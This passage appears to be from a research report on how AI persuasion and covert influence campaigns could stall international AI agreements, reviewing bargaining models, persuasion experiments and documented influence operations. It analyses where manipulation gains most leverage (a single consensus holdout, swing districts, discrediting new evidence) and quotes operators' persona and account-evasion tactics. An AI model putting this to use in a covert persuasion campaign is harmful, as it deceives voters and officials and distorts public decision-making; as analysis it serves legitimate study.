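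The simple model makes a counterintuitive prediction when the two sides have different costs of waiting. Suppose a campaign convinces only state A that the danger is smaller, so A's monthly cost falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 1 and *v* stays at 24. The expected delay rises from 12 to 16 months, which is unsurprising, but A becomes twice as likely as B to give in first, even though A now has the lower cost of waiting.

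This happens because each side has to concede at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between conceding and waiting. A's rate therefore depends on B's cost, which has not changed. B has to concede more slowly to keep A indifferent, even though nobody has changed B's mind. Real governments are unlikely to behave like this, so the simple formula is a poor guide to what happens when only one side is influenced.

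Fearon's second version fixes the problem by assuming that each state knows its own cost of delay but not its rival's. States with lower costs then hold out longer. He sets the extra value of getting the preferred deal rather than the other one at 1 a year, and on that scale lets each state's cost fall anywhere between 1 and 2. A state with cost *c* plans to hold out for (1/*r*) × ln(*c*/(2(*c* − 1))) years, where *r* is the discount rate and ln is the natural logarithm. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a state with a cost of 1.8 would concede after about 14 months, and one with a cost of 1.5 after about four years, unless its rival conceded first.

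In this version of the model, uncertainty about the rival also causes the contest. A state cannot convince its rival that delay hurts it very little just by saying so, because every state would like its rival to believe that. It has to prove the claim by waiting. False information that made a rival look desperate for a deal could therefore prolong the talks, since the deceived government would expect a concession that wasn't coming.

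### Doubt about whether an agreement would hold

In Fearon's model, states don't bargain seriously if neither side expects the other to keep an agreement. They might discuss how to make verification possible, sign vague statements for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. The longer it takes to detect cheating, the fewer deals states can enforce. A campaign that convinced governments that nobody could verify limits on AI might therefore end negotiations before any disagreement over terms arose.

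Fearon cites much evidence that deciding who backs down is often at least as hard as preventing cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, studied the 1978 Bonn economic summit and found little evidence that fear of cheating had hampered the negotiations. But Fearon points out that studies of serious negotiations tend to miss cases where states never started negotiating because they saw no way to enforce a deal. AI may be such a case. Beijing opposes outside access to models and training, so doubts about enforcement could matter more than this evidence suggests.

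### Approval at home

Governments also need support at home for any deal they negotiate. In 1988 Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a government bargains with other states and, at the same time, with the legislators, officials and interest groups whose approval it needs. He called the set of deals that could win this approval the government's win-set. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

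Suppose negotiators rate possible AI agreements from 0 for no restrictions to 100 for a complete halt. State A could get any deal up to 60 approved, and state B could get any deal of 50 or more approved, so they can settle between 50 and 60. If a campaign in A lowers its limit to 45, no deal can pass in both countries, even if both heads of government still want one. If the campaign lowers the limit only to 55, a deal remains possible but will be less strict.

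A small win-set can also strengthen a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject further concessions. A government might therefore tolerate or even encourage opposition at home to get better terms. But it could misjudge how much opposition it needs and sign a deal that it cannot get approved.

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. A campaign against a treaty has to change only four minds if 70 senators support it, but 19 if 85 do. Presidents can avoid the vote by using a political declaration or an executive agreement, but a later president can usually abandon these more easily than a treaty.

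The need for domestic approval may also explain why real bargaining so closely resembles a war of attrition. Fearon suggests that leaders avoid making new offers because they would have to persuade agencies and interest groups again each time. AI-generated lobbying could make this persuasion take longer, even if it never turned a majority against the agreement.

### One refusal under consensus

Under consensus rules, any one party can block an agreement, as 34 US senators together can block a treaty. If each of 20 parties independently has a 5 per cent chance of opposing an agreement, the chance that it is blocked is 64 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, at least seven of the 20 would have to oppose the agreement to block it, and the chance of that would be about one in 30,000.

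Because any party can block a consensus agreement, a campaign against one can concentrate on whichever government is easiest to influence. Raising one party's chance of blocking from 5 to 50 per cent raises the overall chance of a block from 64 to 81 per cent. Raising every party's chance from 5 to 6 per cent would raise it only to 71 per cent.

The chance of a block depends heavily on the assumption that parties decide independently. If all 20 parties always took the same position, the chance would be only 5 per cent. Real governments fall between full independence and full agreement, because allies tend to vote together. Parties can also put pressure on a lone opponent or go ahead without it. Still, a single determined party can be enough to delay an agreement, as Russia did in the autonomous-weapons talks in Geneva.

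### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Economists studying climate change have tested how uncertainty about a shared danger affects cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, divided 500 students into groups of ten and gave them real money. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips to protect the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip earned each member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost €15.

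The students first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding. They then made a single binding decision about how much to contribute. Some groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips, while others knew only that it lay in a range around 150, with every value equally likely.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss for certain, out of 10 | Students who contributed at least what they had pledged |
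|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 condition, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. Cooperation collapsed once the range was twice as wide. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted this sharp change. If a group has bought enough chips to be completely safe, a student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95 after allowing for the lost €0.05. With a range of 10 chips, this raises the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, an expected cost of €1.50. With a range of 20 chips, the expected cost is only €0.75. Holding back pays once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips.

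The theory comes from earlier work on climate treaties. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett argues that when avoiding a catastrophe is valuable enough, countries keep to the agreement because they fear the catastrophe. This deterrent is weaker when nobody knows where the threshold for catastrophe is, because a small contribution is then unlikely to determine whether it is crossed.

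Doubt about how bad the catastrophe would be seems to matter less. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) found that people in an experiment still cooperated when they were unsure of the damage. But a campaign that lowered everyone's estimate of the damage could still undermine cooperation. If the students had expected to lose €9 instead of €15, the dividing line would have fallen to about 9.5 chips. By the same theory, cooperation should have failed even with a threshold between 145 and 155.

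Real negotiations last longer than one round, and evidence can improve along the way. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) therefore uses a ten-round game, played by 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If a group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to either $84–$156 or $108–$132.

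By the end, 90 per cent of the groups that knew the threshold had contributed at least $120, compared with 70 per cent of those given the more precise warning, 40 per cent of those given the vaguer one and 30 per cent of those that stayed uncertain. The difference between 30 and 70 per cent was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each condition. But the precise warning significantly increased contributions in the second half, so early uncertainty had not permanently prevented cooperation. Still, only two of the ten groups that received it contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

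For AI, the closest equivalent to the threshold might be the level of capability or computing power at which a model becomes catastrophically dangerous. Expert estimates of that level surely differ by far more than 10 per cent. If governments behaved like the students, uncertainty would already be well past the point where cooperation collapses, and adding more would change little. A campaign would do more damage by discrediting new evidence just as it was about to narrow the range of estimates. None of the experiments tested this, because the players always received honest information.

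### What rivals know about each other

Better information does not always make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The team with the highest ability minus safety effort wins, and the less effort it put into safety, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster.

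Let *n* be the number of teams, *μ* the importance of ability compared with risk-taking, and *e* the enmity between teams, where 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is no greater than *e*, a disaster is more likely if every team knows every ability than if no team knows any, including its own, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. The chance of a disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) with that knowledge and 1 − *μ*/(*en*) without it. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* equal to 1, the knowledge raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent.

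The effect of information on risk depends on the teams' enmity, *e*. If *e* falls to 0.5 in the same example, the risk is zero when the teams know nothing, 56 per cent when each knows only its own ability, and 42 per cent when they all know everything. Less hostile rivals may therefore be safer sharing what they know than keeping it to themselves.

The model contains no negotiation, so it cannot predict delay directly. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. States may need to share information to agree on limits, even though sharing it can make their race more dangerous until those limits take effect. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) describes a practical version of this problem. Results of tests for dangerous capabilities often reflect a model's overall ability, so a developer could learn from a competitor's results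 that it is falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. A government that wanted to stall could cite this risk as a respectable reason not to share test results.

False information could have a similar effect. A leader that wrongly believed its rival was close might take unnecessary risks and become less willing to discuss a pause.

### What such models cannot show

In the simple war of attrition, the same prize and costs can lead to either a long delay or an immediate concession. An observer therefore cannot tell from the length of a negotiation whether anyone has manipulated the prize or the costs.

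The models also restrict what states can offer each other. Fearon's basic version allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually agree on something in between. In standard models where states know each other's preferences and can propose any compromise, states typically agree immediately. Delay can occur when states hide how much they need a deal, but the theory then no longer predicts a single length of delay. Fearon lists other causes of delay that his model leaves out, including the complexity of the subject, scientific disagreement and the time it takes to build support at home. AI influence could worsen any of these without changing *v* or *c*.

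It is also unclear which payoffs to put into the formulas. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that it seems very hard to predict the effects of highly advanced AI on international relations, because both the technology and societies' responses to it are uncertain. If so, nobody can say with confidence whether a superintelligence race is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Governments may also disagree about which it is, and a government that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma will race even if its rival would have cooperated.

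Most importantly, the models take changes in belief as given. They can estimate what happens if a government's confidence in its rival falls from 70 to 60 per cent, but not whether an AI system could cause that fall. Answering that question requires evidence on how far AI changes people's minds and whether officials are as easy to persuade as ordinary voters.

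## How far AI can change the minds of voters and officials

A ten-minute conversation with an AI system can move people's opinions on a political question by several points on a 100-point scale, and sometimes by more than ten. Most of the effect fades within months, and few people would have such a conversation outside an experiment, so the effect on a whole country would usually be tiny. Officials and legislators matter more to an international agreement than voters do, but nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether AI can persuade them.

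### Tests against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved opinion than the control conversation did.

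| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, and about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
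| AI systems | An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | About 13 |

No individual human did better than the AI average. The coached debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

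The effects had mostly faded, though, when 2,782 participants rated the proposals again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

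### Tests on voters

Voters with settled opinions are harder to persuade. Before the 2024 US presidential election, David Rand and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Smithsonian Magazine reported that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris model, while Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about ten points.

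Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the overall American effect at two to three points, about a third of which remained after a month. They add that the same team's experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure that would have legalised psychedelic drugs produced double-digit shifts. Most Americans had firm views on Trump and Harris but had probably thought much less about psychedelics. An agreement on AI would be more like the ballot measure in this respect, so its supporters and opponents might find voters fairly easy to persuade.

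Not every experiment has found AI more persuasive than other methods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on about 10,400 people in which chatbots were about as persuasive as videos. The first used a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, and the second used real campaign advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Five weeks after the first experiment, the chatbot and the video had both kept a little over half their effect.

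### What makes a model persuasive

The number of factual claims a model makes best explains these differences. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The most effective instruction they gave the models was, in effect, to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion on average.

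Instructions to tell stories or listen sympathetically worked less well, and some did worse than the simple instruction. This may be why Chen and colleagues found no advantage for AI, since they based their instructions on training materials for door-to-door canvassers, which emphasise rapport and listening. They also used older models than the 2026 experiments did.

The 2026 experiments tested the explanation more directly by limiting the AI to replying at human speed and length. Normally, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared. It is less clear why the number of claims matters. A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or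 it might make the case look strong.

Further training also makes models more persuasive. In one method, a model writes at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, picks the reply most likely to persuade. This added about 2.3 points for openly available models. It raised one small model from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. A government or lobby group would therefore not need a leading company's permission to build a persuasive chatbot.

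Personalisation, meaning arguments tailored to information about each person, added only 0.4 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. On this evidence, a campaign against an AI agreement would gain more from a long list of claims about the agreement's costs than from the secret psychological profiles that people often fear.

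### Persuasion and accuracy

Models that make more claims tend to get a larger share of them wrong. In the 2025 British experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were rated accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by about 16 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

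The false claims seem to be a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it works. In one test, telling the model to make things up led to more inaccurate claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the election experiments, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts.

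Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A chatbot could therefore misstate, for example, what inspectors would be allowed to see under an AI treaty, and persuade people of it without anyone intending to deceive them.

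### Treaties and rules for AI

No experiment appears to have tested whether AI can change people's minds about an international agreement on AI. The study of 707 British issues included foreign policy and national security, but its main results combine all subjects.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the study closest to AI policy. It had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six models, or chat about travel as a control. Of the 65 proposals, 34 concerned AI chatbots, including one that they should be predictable and inoffensive by default. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, yet about 44 per cent of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens read balanced material, question experts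 and discuss the issues.

This suggests that ordinary conversations with a chatbot can inform people about AI policy as well as mislead them. But rules on how chatbots behave in conversation are very different from a cap on training runs, which would involve foreign rivals, secret inspections and a disputed risk of catastrophe.

In a set of experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to consider real petitions on eight causes, including nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

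### From a conversation to a country

These effects apply only to people who have the conversation. The estimated effect on national support is the shift per conversation multiplied by the share of voters who have one. If a conversation moves support by 10 points and 2 per cent of voters have one, national support moves by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 points.

The national shift would shrink further as the effect faded. In the 2025 British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month, which would leave a shift of about 0.08 points. If only 15 per cent remained after ten months, as in the later experiments, the shift would be 0.03 points.

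Even the initial 0.2 points would take a large campaign. In a country with 100 million voters, 2 per cent is two million people, who at 14 minutes each would spend about 470,000 hours talking to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost between $48 and $74 for each voter persuaded, including the cost of getting people's attention. If the campaign produced a net gain of 200,000 supporters, it would therefore cost roughly $10 million to $15 million. Conventional campaigning would cost $20 million at their estimate of $100 a voter, but they think it is currently much easier to expand.

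A company that runs a popular chatbot would not have to find an audience if it changed how its model discussed AI treaties, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. To use invented figures, if 30 per cent of voters discussed the subject with such a model and each moved by only one point, national support would move by 0.3 points, more than in the campaign above. No evidence here shows a company doing this.

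### Do paid participants overstate the effect?

Most participants in these experiments were paid, and they had agreed to give the chat their attention. Someone scrolling through a phone has made no such agreement and can close the chat, ignore it or hear the opposite argument an hour later. For these reasons, Vargiu and Nai think it is unclear how the effects would carry over to real politics. The long, fact-heavy conversations that worked best in the 2025 British experiments are probably also the ones people are least likely to have by choice.

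The main replies to these objections come from the same experiments. In the British study, participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they carried on for an average of seven. Shifts that last for months are hard to explain as careless answers or attempts to please the researchers. The people who signed petitions also gave their real names to real organisations.

None of this shows how people respond when they come across a persuasive chatbot in ordinary life. Chen and colleagues accounted for the cost of reaching voters, but only in a simulation based on their survey experiments. Until there is good evidence from natural settings, it seems sensible to treat the laboratory figures as an upper estimate for most campaigns. If paying participants doubled the effect, for instance, the national shift would be 0.1 points instead of 0.2. The share of voters reached is even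 more uncertain. If it were one in 1,000 instead of one in 50, the shift would fall from 0.2 points to 0.01.

Participants in the American election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made the effect smaller than it would be in a covert campaign.

### When a small shift could matter

A shift of 0.2 points could decide a referendum in which 50.1 per cent of voters supported an agreement. But few AI agreements are likely to face a referendum, and a legislator deciding how to vote would hardly notice such a change in the polls.

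A campaign would do better to concentrate on the places that elect undecided legislators. Half a million conversations would move support by 0.05 points if they were spread across 100 million voters. In a few small states with five million voters between them, the same number of conversations would reach one voter in ten and move support by one point.

An AI system could also try to get opponents of the agreement to act, without changing anyone's mind. At the rates found in the petition results, 100,000 conversations would produce about 13,000 to 20,000 extra signatures, while moving national opinion by only 0.01 points. Legislators may well notice thousands of names. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, so a campaign would not need to win over its critics.

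In the petition experiments, the approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue raised signing by 16 points, the smallest increase among the eight approaches tested in the second experiment.

Because the effects fade, a campaign just before a ratification vote could still have most of its initial effect when the vote took place, but one that began early in a nine-year negotiation would require repeated conversations. Nobody yet knows whether repeating them would keep adding to the effect or soon stop making a difference.

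### Officials and legislators

No published experiment appears to have tested AI persuasion on serving legislators, diplomats or senior officials. The experiments described above used ordinary adults, largely from online survey panels, so the claims below about officials are inferences.

Officials are probably harder to persuade than the public because they know more. In the 2026 experiments, AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. This is weak evidence because the figures compare AI with human persuaders and don't show its total effect, and because even the better-informed participants presumably knew far less than a treaty negotiator. Officials also hear from several sides, while the participants heard only one.

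Staff can check what an AI system tells an official. If each claim took five minutes to verify, the 37 claims in a typical AI conversation would take about three hours. That is too long for a meeting, but a ministry could easily do it before a decision. Many officials also follow instructions or a party line, so changing their minds would not necessarily change how they act.

Officials usually know who is lobbying them, and this seems to weaken an AI's influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing participants a chatbot's exact instructions before the conversation, which disclosed its intent to persuade, made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning also offered some protection. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive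 abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they believed it was politically biased.

An AI's persuasiveness seems to depend less on what people think it is than on what they think its goal is. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) reports that a model was also equally persuasive whether researchers described it to participants as American or Chinese. Governments might therefore be wrong to assume that their citizens will ignore a rival's chatbot.

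Officials are probably harder to persuade than voters, but each one matters much more. Changing the mind of a single undecided senator could do more to stop a treaty than moving national support by 0.2 points. In the trust model described earlier, a government that needs to be 67 per cent confident in its rival, and is 70 per cent confident, would refuse to restrain its AI programme if its confidence fell by four points. An immediate shift of 13 points would be enough to cause this, but the 1.9 points that remained after several months would not. The comparison is rough because the experiments measured agreement with policies, not confidence in a foreign government.

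Few ministers are likely to debate a lobbyist's chatbot for a quarter of an hour, but they do read briefings, and the 2025 British experiments suggest that a short AI-written message has about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Ministers may also rely on models as advisers, which would give AI influence without any lobbying. Using AI to train human lobbyists looks less promising, because after AI coaching, human debaters made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation but did not become significantly more persuasive.

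### Persuasion in favour of an agreement

Supporters of an agreement can use the same tools. The AI that got more people to sign petitions did so for causes including nuclear disarmament. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-written messages changed attitudes to policies such as a carbon tax. If both sides ran campaigns of similar size, much of their effect might cancel out.

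Opponents could still have two advantages. The rules for approving treaties often let a minority block an agreement, so opponents may need to persuade fewer people. AI companies, some of which would face limits under an agreement, also decide what their models will argue for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that a version of GPT-5.6 declined in five of ten test runs to argue for a flat tax that would cost poorer people more. If some models similarly refused to argue for limits on AI but agreed to argue against them, supporters would have fewer or weaker models to choose from.

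Mobilisation could also help bring about an agreement. Since it mostly affects people who already agree with a cause, it would help whichever side had more supporters who had not yet acted. If most voters already favoured limits on AI, AI-driven petitions could put more pressure on a reluctant government to sign an agreement than on a willing one to abandon it.

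## Information operations aimed at AI policy and at treaties

An information operation is an organised effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it or that the participants are working together. It can reach people who never sought its message, whereas a chatbot can persuade only the people who talk to it. Two campaigns linked to China have tried to influence the American debate about AI, and an American lobby group has paid influencers to warn about Chinese AI. The Chinese campaigns reached almost nobody, and none of the three targeted a treaty. Campaigns against agreements on other subjects have had more success, but politicians openly helped them, and AI did not write their posts.

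### What AI makes cheaper

Operators usually start from an existing grievance, because joining an argument is easier than starting one. The grievance may be reasonable, and Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Influence Campaigns* that coordinated accounts can manipulate people with accurate information. Someone opposed to an AI treaty might use the worry that foreign inspectors would learn American companies' secrets. Operators could find such worries by having AI summarise thousands of local news stories, though a person could find this one quickly by reading the news.

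The operators then create personas to voice the grievance. AI can quickly write a biography, produce a profile picture and keep up a posting history in almost any language. It helps less with getting accounts past a platform's checks or replacing accounts that the platform closes.

AI saves information operations the most on producing content. The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous American news site, published 94 articles in less than four months. Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, ran the articles through an AI detector, which flagged 69 per cent as entirely AI-generated and another 28 per cent as partly so. The site's public code showed that an AI reviewer suggested corrections, and that somebody typically dealt with all of them in 44 seconds and published the article ten seconds later. The site's reporter Michael Chen, who seems to have been an AI agent, asked an AI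 policy campaigner for a written interview about a bill in Tennessee.

Spreading the message is harder. Johnston found only four posts on Twitter that linked to Acutus, and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the site had almost no traffic. AI can post around the clock and make fake accounts repeat each other, but it can't make real people read the posts. Operators who want an audience still have to buy advertisements, pay someone with followers, or hope that a journalist or politician repeats the claim.

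Finally, operators measure the response and adjust. AI can test many versions of a message at once, but operators learn nothing from a post that nobody reads. Even a visible response can be hard to interpret. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) describes how Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake American accounts, secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston in 2016. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came. An outsider who doesn't know what the agency wanted cannot say whether it succeeded.

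How much AI saves a campaign depends on how the campaign spends its money. If AI made writing and images free, a campaign that spends 20 per cent of its budget on them, and the rest on accounts, advertisements and influencers, would save only 20 per cent, while one that spends 80 per cent on them would save 80 per cent. These shares are invented, but they suggest that AI helps most with cheap campaigns that post in bulk, which also tend to have the fewest readers.

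### The China-linked campaigns

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. According to OpenAI, both groups wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, used software that hid their location, and probably originated in China.

OpenAI named one group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, they posted short comments and images claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a real regional newspaper's report about a power grid operator's auction, and posted them on X next to links to genuine news stories. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks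 on one of them.

The operators also uploaded work reports for ChatGPT to edit, which gave OpenAI an unusual view of their plans. One report described how to build trustworthy Facebook personas from lifestyle posts and comments on current affairs, combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements, and keep backup accounts so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Despite this planning, the operators do not appear to have found an audience.

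The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. Its operators asked for the cartoons to show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI could not identify the operators' employer, though some prompts resembled the work of China's public security system.

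Accounts on X connected with this group also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI's models do not seem to have written those posts. OpenAI inferred the connection from accounts that reposted each other's messages or quoted the same unrelated post within hours.

OpenAI used the Breakout Scale to judge how far the activity had spread. Nimmo designed the scale because outsiders can rarely measure changes in opinion but can see where a message spreads.

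| Category | How far the message travels |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading further |
| Three | It spreads between communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

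OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One because most of its posts got little or no response. It gave "Data Center Bandwagon" no separate rating and found no meaningful spread beyond the operators' own accounts. By Nimmo's definitions, "Data Center Bandwagon" might belong in Category Two because the operators posted on several platforms, but the higher rating would not mean that more people believed it.

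The scale measures an operation's opportunity to influence people more than its actual influence. Nimmo notes that a politician may repeat an operation's message in a debate and colleagues may reject it. A legislator who already opposed a treaty might repeat an operation's false claim about it, which would raise the operation's category without changing a vote.

OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs data centres to train and run its models, and it benefits if the public associates opposition to data centres with Beijing. Nimmo, who invented the scale, now works for OpenAI on the team that applied it. Outsiders cannot see the prompts on which OpenAI based its attribution. But the company had little reason to understate the campaigns' success, and X independently suspended a set of the accounts it had identified.

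Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* reports that Nimmo also told reporters the operation had not created the debate. Polls support his claim. Axios cites one in which 32 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their area and 40 per cent supported them. A Gallup poll cited in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put local opposition at 70 per cent. The gap may be due to differences in the questions, but either result represents millions of people who did not need the operation to form an opinion.

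### The campaign by Build American AI

Domestic groups can also hide who is paying for a message. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Investors and executives in the AI industry, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund it. By spring 2026 it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

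Its offshoot Build American AI is a non-profit, so it does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising in its first months. The group's stated aim was a single set of federal rules on AI instead of separate rules in each state.

In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz described another part of its work in WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. A marketing agency employee and several influencers who had received offers gave WIRED the details. The campaign had two phases, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*. In the first, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. One of them, who had 1.4 million followers, labelled her post as an advertisement but didn't name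 the sponsor. When The Insider checked later, the post mentioned a partnership with Build American AI.

In the next phase, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented China's technological progress as a threat to Americans. In a sample script, the speaker has just learned that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI, and she fears that China could get her children's personal data and take American jobs. OpenAI and Palantir, a data analysis company, both denied funding Leading the Future or Build American AI, but OpenAI's denial did not cover Brockman's own donations.

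This campaign was very different from the Chinese ones because the influencers were real people speaking to their own followers, and an American organisation was taking part in American politics. Viewers did not always know who was paying, which mattered because the sponsor's backers would profit from lighter regulation. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* called the campaign secret, which would be misleading if readers took it to mean that fake identities or a foreign government were involved.

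Acutus may belong to the same network, although the evidence is circumstantial. Johnston connects the site to a public relations firm whose clients include the consultancy Targeted Victory. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. About 15 per cent of the site's articles were about AI, and many of the others favoured unrelated industries. Acutus is probably the site Barnett describes as a company's apparent attempt to discredit its critics, but nobody has shown that OpenAI or Leading the Future paid for it, and both have distanced themselves from it.

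The industry also spends money openly. Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A donor who supports both candidates probably cares more about how they will vote on AI than about what their voters think of AI.

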